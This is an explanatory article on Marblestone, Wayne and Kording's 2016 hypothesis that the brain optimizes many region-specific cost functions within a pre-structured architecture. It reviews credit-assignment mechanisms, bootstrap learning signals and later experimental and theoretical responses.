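# Marblestone, Wayne and Kording's "Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience" (2016)

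## What does the paper claim?

*Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), by Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording, is a theoretical paper proposing that the brain learns roughly as artificial neural networks do, by measuring how badly it is doing at something and adjusting its connections to do better. Engineers usually give an artificial network one such measure, but the authors think the brain generates many of its own, which differ between regions and change as the animal grows up. They also think the brain does this learning within structures that exist before it starts to learn.

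In 2016 Marblestone worked at the MIT Media Lab, Wayne at Google DeepMind in London, and Kording at Northwestern University and the Rehabilitation Institute of Chicago. They posted a preprint in June under a nearly identical title, *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016), in which they credit the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth with the discussions that led to the paper. They published the final version in *Frontiers in Computational Neuroscience* on 14 September as a "Hypothesis and Theory" article, an accurate label because they report no experiment of their own. Van Gerven and Bohte later reprinted it in *Artificial Neural Networks as Models of Neural Information Processing* (2018).

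The authors wanted to reconnect neuroscience and machine learning, which had drifted apart. Neuroscientists had been studying neural codes, dynamics and circuits, and had found a huge variety of brain areas and cell types. Machine learning researchers had mostly been picking a measure of performance and optimizing it by brute force, often starting from a simple and fairly uniform network. Neuroscience had inspired those networks, but many of the big advances since then had come from the mathematics of optimization. A year later, *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a DeepMind review by Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, similarly complained that researchers in the two fields had come to talk and collaborate less.

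Marblestone, Wayne and Kording thought the time was right to bring deep learning and neuroscience together because machine learning had started to look a bit more like the brain. Engineers were building networks with dedicated parts for attention and memory. They were also using more complicated training goals, which varied between layers or during training. In adversarial networks, for instance, one network learns to produce fake data while another learns to spot the fakes, so part of the system supplies the training signal for the rest.

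### Learning as optimization

An artificial neural network consists of simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A weight corresponds roughly to the strength of a synapse, the junction between two neurons in the brain.

The smallest possible network has one input, one weight and one output. It could turn the distance to a cup into a command for the arm muscles by multiplying the distance by the weight. If the distance is 2 and the right command is 6, the weight should be 3. But the weight starts at 1, so the network outputs 2. A cost function (also called a loss function) measures how wrong that output is. A common choice is the squared error, here (2 − 6)² = 16.

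Gradient descent lowers the cost step by step. Calculus gives the slope of the cost with respect to the weight, which is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. The slope is negative, so raising the weight lowers the cost. Raising the weight by a tenth of the slope's size, from 1 to 2.6, increases the output to 5.2 and reduces the cost from 16 to 0.64. A second step brings the weight to 2.92 and the cost below 0.03.

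This is easy with one weight. But a large network has millions of weights or more, spread over many layers, which makes it hard to work out how much each connection contributed to the error and how much to change it. This problem is called credit assignment. Artificial networks normally solve it with backpropagation, which passes error derivatives (the slopes from the example) backwards from the output, layer by layer.

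A learner also needs a signal to learn from, and machine learning researchers distinguish three cases. In supervised learning, a teacher supplies the right output. In the example, the right output was 6, so the network's command was too weak by 4. In reinforcement learning, the network gets only a reward signal, a single number for how well things went. A score of −16 doesn't show whether the command was too weak or too strong, so the network has to try variations and check whether the score improves. This is why reinforcement learning is generally much less efficient than supervised learning. In unsupervised learning, there is neither a teacher nor a score, and the signal comes from regularities in the input. For example, a network could predict where the cup will appear a moment from now and use the difference between its prediction and the next image as its error.

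An animal gets fairly little supervised information and an enormous amount of raw experience. But Marblestone and colleagues see no reason why a generic unsupervised learner, however powerful, would learn precisely what a human needs to know, in the order they need to know it. In most of their proposal, they try to explain how evolution got around this problem.

### The three hypotheses

The proposal has three parts:

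1. "The brain optimizes cost functions."
2. There are many different cost functions: each area of the brain may have its own, and they change as the brain develops.
3. Optimization takes place within a "pre-structured architecture", one that suits the computational problems an animal's behavior poses.

The paper's three hypotheses line up fairly well with the decisions an engineer makes when building a network. *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019), which Wayne and Kording later wrote with many co-authors, lists those decisions as the learning rule, the objective function (the quantity to optimize) and the architecture.

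Under Hypothesis 1, neurons in a given area can change their properties, such as the strength of their synapses, to get better at the role defined by the cost function. The behavioral evidence comes largely from people's movements, which are sometimes close to optimal in saving energy and limiting the risk of injury. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording suggest that the same kind of optimization shapes the brain's internal representations much more generally, which is a considerable extrapolation from evidence about movement.

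Under hypothesis 2, one area might reduce errors in movement while another reduces surprise at visual input. An area could compute its own cost function, for example by checking how well it models its inputs, or receive one from elsewhere in the brain. The cost functions could also change with age. An infant's visual system might train first on simple contrasts and later on faces. Crude innate signals, which the authors call bootstrap cost functions, could start this process.

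Hypothesis 1 might be trivial. Physicists can describe the laws of motion as minimizing a quantity called action, and evolution optimizes fitness over long periods. Marblestone and colleagues point out that one can construct a cost function for any dynamics after the fact, by integrating the system's trajectory. In this sense the brain does optimize something, but so does any other physical system, such as a river.

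Marblestone, Wayne and Kording therefore make two stronger claims about the brain, neither of which is true of a river. The first is that the brain has powerful mechanisms for credit assignment, so it can improve a global outcome in a many-layered network by adjusting each neuron according to its contribution. The second is that the brain has mechanisms for specifying exactly which cost functions its networks train on, which lets evolution tune those functions to the animal's needs.

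Either claim could be false even if the other is true. If neurons only followed local rules, such as strengthening connections between cells that fire together, the brain might have finely tuned goals but no good way of training deep networks to meet them. If the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, were very good at credit assignment but used it everywhere for the same purpose, the claim about tunable cost functions would be hard to defend. The authors seem to have become slightly more cautious about credit assignment as they revised. In the preprint they called local self-organization "insufficient" to explain how well the brain learns, and in the published version "likely insufficient".

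Marblestone, Wayne and Kording also hedge by saying that the brain is an optimization machine "at least in part", because genes may specify some circuits almost completely. They admit that they have not formally specified either the architecture or a cost function that someone could measure directly from neural data. This is a weakness, because if nobody can measure a cost function from neural recordings, the case for the theory depends on finding the cells and pathways that generate and deliver error signals, and in 2016 knowledge of these was limited.

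### Structure that comes before learning

Marblestone and colleagues argue, for two reasons, that even a brain with good cost functions and good learning rules could not start out as a blank slate, or at least that it would never reach complex cognition if it did.

The first reason is efficiency. Programmers use different data structures for different problems, such as stacks for recursion and trees for finding the nearest match to an item, and a suitable structure leaves much less to work out. The second reason is that training requires the right error signal to reach the right region at the right time, with the right learning rule active when it arrives. At least some of the routing for this must exist before learning begins.

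Several of the brain's specialized structures evolved before the cortex. The authors suggest that the cortex may have evolved as a trainable module, with the older structures directing its training. They list many specialized structures and the problems each might solve.

The paper associates the hippocampus with memory retrieval. The hippocampal area CA3 may act as a content-addressable memory, which finds a stored item by resemblance instead of by address, the usual method in computers. Part of a pattern can then retrieve the whole. The neighboring dentate gyrus may keep similar memories apart, and an input that matches nothing in memory becomes a new memory. The authors had an engineering reason to like this idea, because adding a content-addressable memory had recently let deep networks solve problems they couldn't solve before.

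The paper links routing to the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, and the thalamus, through which information from other areas flows. Neurons in the cortex connect densely only with their neighbors, but distant areas sometimes need to exchange information without interference, so the brain needs something like a switchboard. In standard models of movement, the basal ganglia control whether an action goes ahead by inhibiting an area of motor cortex or releasing it from inhibition. The paper draws on models in which they control traffic between cortical areas in the same way, by releasing a relay in the thalamus that links them. Dopamine-related activity would train the basal ganglia, by reinforcement, to release the right relay at the right time. More speculatively, the paper suggests that the basal ganglia help determine when and how the cortex itself learns. Their main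 circuits are old enough to have this role, since they date back to our common ancestor with the lamprey, over 500 million years ago.

The paper pairs the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, with predictive control. Feedback from the body arrives late, so an animal that moves quickly needs a model to predict what a command will do. The model needs constant correction because the body and its surroundings keep changing. The authors think the cerebellum uses motor errors to keep the model up to date. The cerebellum's wiring appears to run largely in one direction, and its tiny granule cells outnumber all the brain's other neurons. Of the three pairings, this one has the most direct evidence, since damage to the cerebellum destroys the ability to adapt to a changing body. The cerebellum also seems to estimate time intervals when no movement is involved, perhaps because timing poses the same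 computational problem.

The authors call all of these mappings tentative, including the one for the cerebellum, and present them as a sketch that mostly summarizes what other computational neuroscientists had already suggested. They also say it is far from established which brain processes come from optimizing cost functions, which from other kinds of self-organization, and which from genes. The general hypothesis is therefore better supported than any particular mapping, since neuroscientists agree that the brain has old, anatomically distinct parts but not on what each part computes.

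### Separating the optimizer from the cost functions

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording attribute much of deep learning's success to separating the optimization method from the problem-specific design. Backpropagation is a general-purpose optimizer, so an engineer can apply it unchanged to a new problem, such as playing the quiz game Jeopardy, and concentrate on designing the right cost function and training procedure.

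Marblestone and colleagues suggest that evolution also separated the optimization algorithm from the cost functions. If the whole cortex shares one optimization algorithm, a mutation that improves the algorithm improves every area at once, while a mutation that alters one area's cost function can improve that area without disturbing the others. Evolution could then improve the algorithm and the cost functions independently, and so make faster progress. Specifying a cost function from which an animal can quickly learn a solution may also take far fewer biological resources than specifying the solution itself.

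Marblestone, Wayne and Kording don't claim to know how the brain might separate an optimizer from its cost functions, and they say it is an open question whether the brain separates them at all. One possibility is that the six-layered cortex is a common optimizer and each area receives its cost function as an extra input, perhaps from another patch of cortex. Another is that some of the wiring within each circuit is fixed and does the optimizing, while the rest varies between areas and sets the cost function.

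This conflicts with a simpler theory of the cortex, in which every area runs the same unsupervised algorithm with the same objective, such as minimizing prediction error, and areas differ in function only because they receive different inputs. In principle, one could test the two views by giving an area of cortex another area's inputs from birth. The simpler theory implies that it should take on the other area's function. If the areas also have different cost functions, it should do so less well.

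Marblestone, Wayne and Kording also reject the idea that the brain trains end to end on a single objective, such as maximizing total reward. They accept that brains have reward signals and learn to predict future reward, but they think this explains only part of how brains learn, because the error signal that trains a particular circuit need not be a reward signal. They do not rule out some slow end-to-end optimization on top of stronger local learning. They acknowledge that many of deep learning's most notable successes, in language, vision and motor control, had come from end-to-end training on a single task, but they expect engineers to make increasing use of multiple cost functions.

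Marblestone, Wayne and Kording write in their conclusion that the brain may have many mechanisms of optimization, which seems slightly inconsistent with their proposal of a single optimizer shared across the cortex. The natural way to reconcile the two is to suppose that the cortex uses one algorithm throughout while older structures, such as the cerebellum, use others, though they don't say this explicitly.

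Marblestone, Wayne and Kording acknowledge that their preference for variety comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky argued that intelligence arises from many simple specialized processes working together, and in related work he described development in stages, with internal critics guiding the learning. When he wrote, it was not yet clear that gradient-based learning could produce powerful representations and behavior. Marblestone and colleagues describe their own proposal as a kind of "society" of cost functions and trainable networks, in which evolution tunes both the structures and the cost functions, much as an engineer tunes a network's settings before training it.

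## How could a brain optimize cost functions, and where would they come from?

For Marblestone and colleagues to be right, the brain must be able to work out how each synapse should change to reduce a cost function, and it must have cost functions worth reducing. The first requirement, known as credit assignment, had long looked like the bigger obstacle because many scientists, including Francis Crick in 1989, doubted that neurons could do anything like backpropagation.

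### Learning by trial and error

The crudest way to reduce a cost is to change one weight slightly, run the network again, and keep the change if the cost fell. If the cost rose, the weight is moved in the other direction. The process is then repeated for the next weight. Marblestone and colleagues call this "twiddle", or serial perturbation. It needs global coordination, since every other synapse has to stay fixed while one changes, and it is very slow. A network with three fully connected layers of 1,000 units, counting the input layer, has a million connections between each pair of adjacent layers, so adjusting every weight once takes 2 million runs of the network.

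Weight perturbation changes all the weights at once by small random amounts. If the cost falls, every weight moves in the direction of its random change, and if the cost rises, every weight moves the opposite way. This tests all the weights at the same time, but it mixes each weight's effect with the effects of all the others. For example, if raising weight A by 0.01 lowers the cost by 0.04, and lowering weight B by 0.01 raises the cost by 0.01, a trial that does both lowers the cost by 0.03. The network then raises A, which is right, and lowers B, which is wrong. These mistakes cancel out over enough trials, but a network with 2 million weights needs a lot of them.

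Node perturbation adds the noise to the neurons' activity instead. A synapse affects the cost only through the neuron it feeds, so it is enough to find out whether that neuron should have been more or less active, then adjust each incoming synapse according to how active its input was. The example network has 2 million weights but only 2,000 units outside the input layer. The variance of the gradient estimate grows with the number of quantities perturbed, so it is roughly 1,000 times as large for weight perturbation as for node perturbation. Averaging over trials reduces the variance in proportion to their number, so weight perturbation needs about 1,000 times as many trials for an equally reliable estimate.

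Backpropagation adds no such noise. For a given example, it calculates the exact slope for every weight with one forward and one backward pass, however large the network is.

Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, calculated how fast three methods train a single layer of linear units. With each method at its fastest setting, gradient descent learns faster than node perturbation by a factor equal to the number of outputs, and node perturbation learns faster than weight perturbation by a factor equal to the number of inputs. They confirmed this in simulations with 20 inputs and 25 outputs, where weight perturbation is roughly 500 times slower than gradient descent. They also found that changing all the weights together scales no better overall than changing them one at a time. These slowdowns are something of a worst case,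 because the inputs varied equally in every direction. The perturbation methods do better when a problem effectively has fewer dimensions.

In *Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation*, Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer (2022) later challenged the usual ranking of node perturbation above weight perturbation for tasks that extend over time. One perturbation of the weights can stay in place for a whole trial, whereas noise in the neurons changes from moment to moment, so node perturbation has more noise to average away in longer trials.

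Inoue (2026), in *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, trained a network with one hidden layer to recognize handwritten digits from a standard dataset. Weight perturbation eventually reached about 97% accuracy, against 97.5–98% for backpropagation. One of the weight perturbation runs that got this far took about 450,000 updates on 4,000 images each, or 1.8 billion image presentations. At ten images a second, day and night, that would take more than five years. After ten passes through the training images, weight perturbation had reached only 90.2%, and backpropagation 97.4%. With five hidden layers, weight perturbation reached only 73.1% in ten passes. So the method can get very good results in a small network, but it needs too many examples for any animal to learn this way from scratch.

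Perturbation is still biologically appealing because each synapse needs only local activity and one global signal, and the brain has chemicals that diffuse widely enough to carry such a signal. Reinforcement learning needs some trial and error anyway, because nobody can directly calculate the slope of a cost that depends on an unknown environment. Node perturbation requires separating a neuron's noise from the rest of its activity, but *Effective Learning with Node Perturbation in Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) offers a version for systems that don't measure the noise directly.

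The argument that brains use something closer to backpropagation is therefore indirect. Perturbation is slow in large networks, but brains are large and learn well, so they probably have a better method.

### Substitutes for backpropagation

Backpropagation calculates a hidden neuron's error by taking the error of each neuron it feeds, multiplying it by the weight of the connection between them, and adding up the results. This is easy on a computer because the program can look up any weight. But synapses transmit in one direction, so a brain would need a separate return path whose strengths kept matching the forward ones as learning changed those. This is called the weight transport problem. Werfel and colleagues list other difficulties. For instance, neurons would have to treat error signals differently from ordinary signals, and learning a movement would require running the network backwards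 in time.

In *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014) found that the weights carrying the error backward don't have to match the forward weights. Their method, feedback alignment, sends the error back through fixed random weights. A network with one neuron per layer shows why this counterintuitive method works.

Suppose the input is 1, the target output is 1, both forward weights start at 0, and the feedback weight happens to be −1. The output is 0, so the error is +1. The feedback connection turns this into −1, which pushes the hidden neuron's activity below zero. This doesn't reduce the error yet. But the output weight changes by the usual rule, the error times the hidden activity, and since the error is positive and the activity is negative, the output weight becomes negative. The output is the hidden activity times the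 output weight, so it is now positive. From then on, pushing the hidden activity further down reduces the error, because the output weight has taken on the sign of the feedback weight.

In a larger network, random feedback helps as long as the change it makes to the hidden layer is, on average, within 90 degrees of the change backpropagation would make. The angle is about 90 degrees at the start of training, so the feedback is useless, but the angle soon shrinks as the forward weights adapt. Lillicrap and colleagues tested this method, called feedback alignment, on handwritten digits with a hidden layer of 1,000 units. Over 20 runs, its average error was 2.1%, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. Randomly removing half of the forward and feedback connections raised feedback alignment's error only to 2.4%.

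It is less clear how well learning through random feedback connections scales. *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Nøkland, 2016) sent the output error straight to every hidden layer through random connections, and drove the training error to zero even in very deep networks. Its test results for fully connected networks were almost as good as backpropagation's. But in *Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways* (2022), ordinary feedback alignment did poorly in a five-layer network that learned digits from a stream of examples. It was also less robust when data was scarce, which is a problem for a theory of how animals learn, because they often have little data to learn from.

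Marblestone and colleagues consider feedback alignment part of a possible mechanism. It removes the need to copy weights but doesn't explain how neurons represent and use the error. From other work, they add the conditions that synapses need some way to normalize their strength and that feedback connections should mostly have the same sign as the forward ones, which anatomists could check.

Contrastive learning doesn't need a separate error signal. The paper's main example is XCAL, an algorithm by the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly for networks with connections running in both directions. First, activity flows forward to produce an output. Then something sets the output neurons to the correct values. The backward connections carry this correction into the hidden layers, and the whole network settles into a stable state that links the input to the right output.

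Each synapse then adjusts according to how activity changed between the early phase and the settled one. Suppose the sending neuron's activity stays at 0.8 while the receiving neuron's rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The product of the two rises from 0.40 to 0.72, so the synapse strengthens, and next time the early activity will be closer to the settled activity. If the product had fallen, the synapse would have weakened. The change in a hidden neuron's activity between the phases serves as the error derivative, so the synapse needs only local information.

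In principle, this works just like backpropagation if the connections in the two directions are equally strong, and related methods still work when they are only roughly equal. But something has to supply the correct output. When the network is predicting its next input, the correct output is the input that arrives a moment later. For most other tasks, the brain would have to generate the correct output itself.

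Marblestone and colleagues acknowledge that these schemes leave some problems unsolved. They are not very worried that real neurons tend to be either excitatory or inhibitory, whereas artificial ones can be both, because this probably doesn't limit what a network can learn. Learning from sequences over time is a harder problem. To train a network whose activity loops back on itself, engineers treat each moment as another layer and run backpropagation backwards through the whole sequence, and the substitutes above have no natural equivalent. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that memory might reduce the problem, because a network that stores everything that happened recently only has to learn what to retrieve. Perturbation doesn't require running backwards. The usual method in *Gradient-Free Training of Recurrent Neural Networks using Random Perturbations* (2024) compares the total error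 over a sequence with and without noise, though the resulting learning signal is still noisy.

Spikes are also a problem because most neurons in mammals communicate in all-or-nothing pulses, while gradient descent needs smooth changes. Researchers had mostly got around this by optimizing a smooth version of the network and then translating it into spikes. Marblestone and colleagues nevertheless conclude that biologically plausible networks can solve the problems of both time and spikes. This seems a bit strong, since they also say the biological realism of the spiking methods is unknown.

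### Why evolution might specify a cost function

An efficient optimizer still needs a cost function. A generic unsupervised learner tends to pick up the strongest regularities in the data, but some things matter to an animal far more than their share of the data suggests. Hands, for example, take up a small part of most scenes and keep changing shape. A learner can ignore them and still predict most of what it sees, but a baby that did so would miss much of what people do.

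Evolution could in theory build in a finished hand detector, but the genes would then have to specify how a hand looks in every pose and from every angle. A crude signal that picks out likely hands should need far less genetic information, though Marblestone and colleagues don't estimate how much less. Some solutions can't be built in at all. A duckling's genes can't contain the appearance of its particular mother, but they can make the duckling store a template of its parent early in life and then use the template to set goals, which help it learn other skills such as foraging.

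The indigo bunting, a migratory songbird, also learns in stages. Young buntings memorize the constellations long before they leave the nest. Later they use this map to navigate when they migrate, and hormones reverse their direction between autumn and spring. A bird that started learning the map only when it needed to migrate would be too late. Marblestone and colleagues think that human development involves similar sequences, in which each stage provides the training signals for the next.

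### How a model learned about hands and gaze

Their best evidence that a crude signal can start complex learning is a computer model from Ullman, Harari and Dorfman's *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (2012). The model learned from 30 videos, about 65 minutes in total, of people walking, moving their hands and handling objects, with no labels marking the hands.

The model instead had a detector for "mover" events, in which something moving makes something stationary move or change. The detector divided the picture into small squares and registered a mover event when a square was stable for two seconds, motion entered and left it within a second, and the square was then stable again but looked different. A hand picking up a cup meets these conditions, but a person walking past doesn't, because the background looks the same afterwards. The detector uses only local motion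 and change, without representing objects.

About 65% of the image patches around mover events contained hands, compared with only 17% of patches selected by general motion and less than 2% of those selected by each of three generic methods for finding salient or informative parts of an image. This shows how much the right bias helped at the time. The generic methods date from around 2010, though, and a stronger unsupervised learner might find hands without that bias.

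The model trained a hand classifier on 2,500 of the mover patches. At first the classifier found only 2% of the hands in the test videos, mostly ones grasping objects, but 97% of its detections were correct. The model then tracked each detected hand for up to two seconds to collect images of it in other positions. It also learned to find hands from their surroundings, by following a chain of body parts from the face to the hand. Hands found by appearance became training examples for finding hands by body posture, and vice versa. After three rounds, the model performed nearly as well as the same algorithms trained on hands that people had labeled.

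Ullman and colleagues also used mover events to teach the model to tell where people are looking. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so at the start of each mover event the model paired an image of the person's face with the direction from the face to the event. After training on videos of seven people, it could estimate an eighth person's gaze almost as accurately as two human observers looking at the same images. Marblestone and colleagues describe this stage as combining hand and face detection, which is slightly inaccurate because the teaching signal came directly from the mover events, not from the trained hand detector. The model also had a ready-made face detector, so it did not learn about gaze from motion alone.

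### Can a learner beat its teacher?

If the brain already has a crude hand detector, how can that detector train anything better than itself? Marblestone and colleagues call this objection a "chicken and egg" problem.

Their answer is that the learner uses different cues. The mover detector responds to motion, so it can't find a hand at rest, but a classifier that learns from its examples can find one by its appearance. Once there are several ways of finding hands, each can supply examples that the others missed. The results support this, since a teacher that was right 65% of the time produced a classifier whose most confident detections were right 97% of the time. Presumably the patches mislabeled as hands showed all sorts of things, while the real hands looked alike, so the classifier mostly learned hands.

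I would expect this to fail when the errors have something in common.

If a machine arm kept moving objects in front of the model, the mover detector would label it as a hand every time, and the classifier would learn to classify the arm as a hand. Ullman and colleagues therefore predict that if young monkeys regularly see an artificial device moving objects, brain regions specialized for hands may come to respond to the device as well.

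### From the model to infants

Mover events were enough to start this kind of learning in the model, given suitable videos and a face detector, but this doesn't establish that babies learn the same way. In the Weizmann Institute's account, *Seeing Like a Baby*, the researchers say they believe babies are born with such pre-wired patterns. Their paper leaves open whether sensitivity to mover events is innate or learned early from an even simpler ability.

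The evidence about infants is better for faces. A simple circuit could detect a face as roughly two dark dots above a line. Marblestone and colleagues point out that babies are drawn to such patterns from birth and develop brain areas for faces later, as one would expect if a crude detector trained a better one. But according to *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults*, researchers still disagree about whether an innate mechanism drives the attraction to faces, and critics have questioned the methods behind reports that fetuses respond to face-like patterns. The same article describes a study of children from 3 to 30 months old, who looked more at hands when people in a video were using them for complex actions. The effect grew with age, which fits gradual learning but doesn't show what started the learning.

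Marblestone and colleagues suggest that bootstrap cost functions could also help children to understand emotions, other people's goals and eventually stories. A story links episodes by cause and effect, often through what the characters want, so a child who already pays attention to people and their goals is better prepared to understand one. They offer several guesses about where the training signals for stories might come from, including imitation of adults and the way the brain chooses which memories to store and recall. Nobody had anything for stories comparable to the specific hand detector from Ullman's group, whose accuracy the group could measure.

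## How did the paper influence NeuroAI, and what has the evidence shown?

Marblestone and colleagues' paper had 617 citations and 200,874 views by April 2026, according to its publisher, Frontiers. It clearly found readers in NeuroAI, the field that uses neuroscience to improve AI and AI to explain the brain, but people can cite a paper without taking up its ideas. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018) cite it in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* for the uncontroversial point that machine learning and neuroscience have interacted a lot, although their criticism of gradient descent as a theory of the brain applies directly to the 2016 paper's first hypothesis.

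The clearest successor is *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019), which Wayne and Kording wrote with 30 others, though not with Marblestone. It had 663 citations in the Scopus database by March 2026. It keeps the 2016 paper's focus on cost functions and architecture, and treats the learning rule as a separate component. The bigger change is that the 2019 paper recommends a method, which is to analyze the brain's circuits in the terms engineers use to design networks, whereas the 2016 paper makes claims about the brain that could turn out to be false, such as that cost functions differ between areas. Someone who thinks the whole cortex has a single objective could still use this method, so the framework's popularity isn't evidence that the brain has many cost functions.

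*Beyond the reducing valve*, a 2026 paper on altered states of consciousness, uses a similar scheme with training data as a fourth component. It treats the free energy principle, an influential theory that the brain minimizes something like surprise, as one class of objective among many. This is close to the 2016 paper's criticism of theories with a single cost function.

### How much do animals learn at all?

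The neuroscientist Anthony Zador raised a more basic doubt in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), where he argues that most animal behavior doesn't come from clever learning algorithms of any kind. Spiders can hunt as soon as they are born, and colts walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of the other species still digs like its biological parents.

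Zador's argument bears on the 2016 paper, though he doesn't cite it. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while another starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If they are equally good as adults, the first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive that month. So evolution should favor fully formed innate behavior wherever possible, and leave to learning only what can't be predicted before birth. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

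Genes can't specify the brain's wiring in much detail, though. Zador estimates that the human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, which can hold 6 × 10⁹ bits at two bits each, so the list is about 600,000 times too long to fit. Zador concludes that the genome must encode compact rules for wiring the brain and doesn't directly encode behaviors or optimization principles.

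This seems to support Marblestone and colleagues' view more than it weakens it. A compact wiring rule could produce a bootstrap cost function, for instance by connecting a crude face detector to a region that learns. Zador also thinks that innate circuits provide a scaffold for faces, places and language, and that learning fills in the particulars. The evidence from deer mice is also less decisive than it looks. Fostering rules out learning to dig from one's parents, but a mouse that inherited a preference for a certain kind of burrow could still learn to dig it by practice. The main disagreement is about how much is left to learn, which probably differs greatly between spiders and people.

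### Testing for gradient descent

Marblestone and colleagues proposed several tests of whether the brain optimizes cost functions. The easiest is to examine the result of learning. If a brain area minimizes some cost, an artificial network trained to minimize the same cost should develop responses like those of the area's neurons. By 2016, researchers had already made such comparisons for vision, working memory and decision making, and these comparisons often show good matches. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, a 2019 review, describes how networks trained to classify images come to resemble visual areas, and how networks trained to navigate develop something like grid cells, which help animals track their location.

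A good match between a network and the brain is weak evidence about which cost function the brain uses. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which models with qualitatively different objectives and architectures predicted the brain's visual representations almost equally well. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, a 2021 paper on inferring objectives from recordings, likewise says that rigorously testing which proposed function a real circuit performs has remained difficult.

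A more direct test would be to track how synapses change during learning. If they follow a gradient, their strengths should change mostly in ways that reduce the cost function, with little rotation (circling that doesn't reduce it). The test would require monitoring large numbers of synapses continuously while altering some of them. Nobody could do this in 2016, and it still seems infeasible.

Even with perfect recordings, the result would be hard to interpret. The steepest direction is the one that reduces the cost most for a step of a given size, so it depends on the metric, the rule for measuring step size. Surace and colleagues compare the problem to that of a mountaineer who plans a route at right angles to the contour lines on a map that someone has secretly skewed. The route still leads to the summit, but it isn't the one an accurate map would give.

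Nobody knows which metric correctly measures the size of a change to a brain's synapses. Strengthening a weak synapse by 0.1 might be a bigger step than strengthening a strong one by 0.1, or it might use more energy. Gradient descent changes the weights w at the rate −ηG⁻¹∂C/∂w, where C is the cost, η is the learning rate and G is a matrix that describes the metric. Engineers usually leave G out, and so assume ordinary distance. But for 1,000 synapses G has 500,500 independent entries, and any of them could vary as the weights change.

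A small example shows how this affects the rotation test. Let two synapses have strengths x and y, and let the cost be x² + xy + y². Its slopes are 2x + y and x + 2y, so if both synapses learn at the same rate, x changes at the rate −(2x + y) and y at −(x + 2y). The rotation is how strongly y's rate depends on x minus how strongly x's rate depends on y, which is −1 − (−1) = 0. If the second synapse learns three times as fast, y changes at −3(x + 2y) and the rotation becomes −3 − (−1) = −2. The cost still falls at every moment, and this is still gradient descent under a different metric, but an experimenter who assumed ordinary distance would see rotation and might wrongly reject the hypothesis.

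This problem has already arisen on a smaller scale. Surace and colleagues describe two groups who used the same cost function to predict how a neuron adjusts its own responsiveness, but got different predictions because they used different metrics. In another case, measurements of how synapses change fit ordinary distance, but Surace and colleagues doubt that the data could rule out a metric based on energy use. They suggest choosing the metric in advance on biological grounds, because otherwise almost any improvement can be described as gradient descent under some metric. The metric affects the path that learning takes but not the location of the minima, so the problem is much less serious for tests of where learning ends up.

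Marblestone and colleagues also suggested disturbing a circuit that has finished learning, which they thought was becoming feasible in motor areas. After a small disturbance, learning should bring the circuit back to the same minimum of its cost function. The test would support a hypothesized cost function only if the circuit reorganized in the particular way that function predicts. Recovery alone would be weak evidence, because a thermostat also returns to its set point without calculating gradients.

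Another open question is how many neurons share one cost function or error signal. The signal could be shared across the whole brain, one area or a small circuit, or be specific to a single cell, and signals could operate at several of these scales at once. Marblestone and colleagues proposed disturbing one spot and measuring how far the resulting learning spreads. Until someone settles this, it is hard to say what "the cost function of an area" refers to.

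### How the cortex might assign credit

Researchers still disagree about how, or whether, the cortex does anything like backpropagation. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, treats the brain's mechanism of credit assignment as not yet established.

O'Reilly, whose XCAL algorithm was the 2016 paper's main example of contrastive learning, disagrees. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026), he argues that only one current theory explains cortical learning at every level, from the mathematics to the chemistry. In that theory, as in XCAL, the error is the change in activity between a prediction and the outcome.

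The proposed circuit runs through the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus. Many fairly weak inputs from higher cortical areas produce a prediction there. Every 100 to 200 milliseconds, a few very strong inputs from a lower area fire in a burst and impose the actual outcome. The pulvinar passes both patterns back to the cortex, one after the other. Each synapse must then detect whether activity rose or fell. O'Reilly thinks two enzymes compete to do this, one strengthening the synapse and the other weakening it. If the strengthening enzyme responds faster, its effect is larger than the other's when activity rises and smaller when activity falls.

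O'Reilly's best evidence is a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues on neurons outside the living brain. They stimulated the neurons on both sides of a synapse for 200 milliseconds, at either 25 or 50 pulses per second in each half, and repeated the pattern ten times. The synapse strengthened when the rate rose from 25 to 50, weakened when it fell from 50 to 25, and showed no net change when the rate stayed constant at either level. On a simple "fire together, wire together" account, constant stimulation at 50 should have strengthened it most. The rising and falling patterns contained the same total stimulation, so only the order can explain their opposite effects.

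This is good evidence that synapses can respond to changes in activity. It doesn't show that activity in a living cortex carries the right error signals, and O'Reilly's explanation still depends on the two enzymes having the right relative speeds.

The main rival theories rely on dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. If ordinary input arrives on one set of branches and error feedback on another, a neuron could receive both at once and wouldn't need two phases. Many neuroscientists doubted that the brain could send each neuron its own error signal. The idea was also hard to test because scientists usually don't know how an individual neuron contributes to a behavior, as MIT's McGovern Institute explains.

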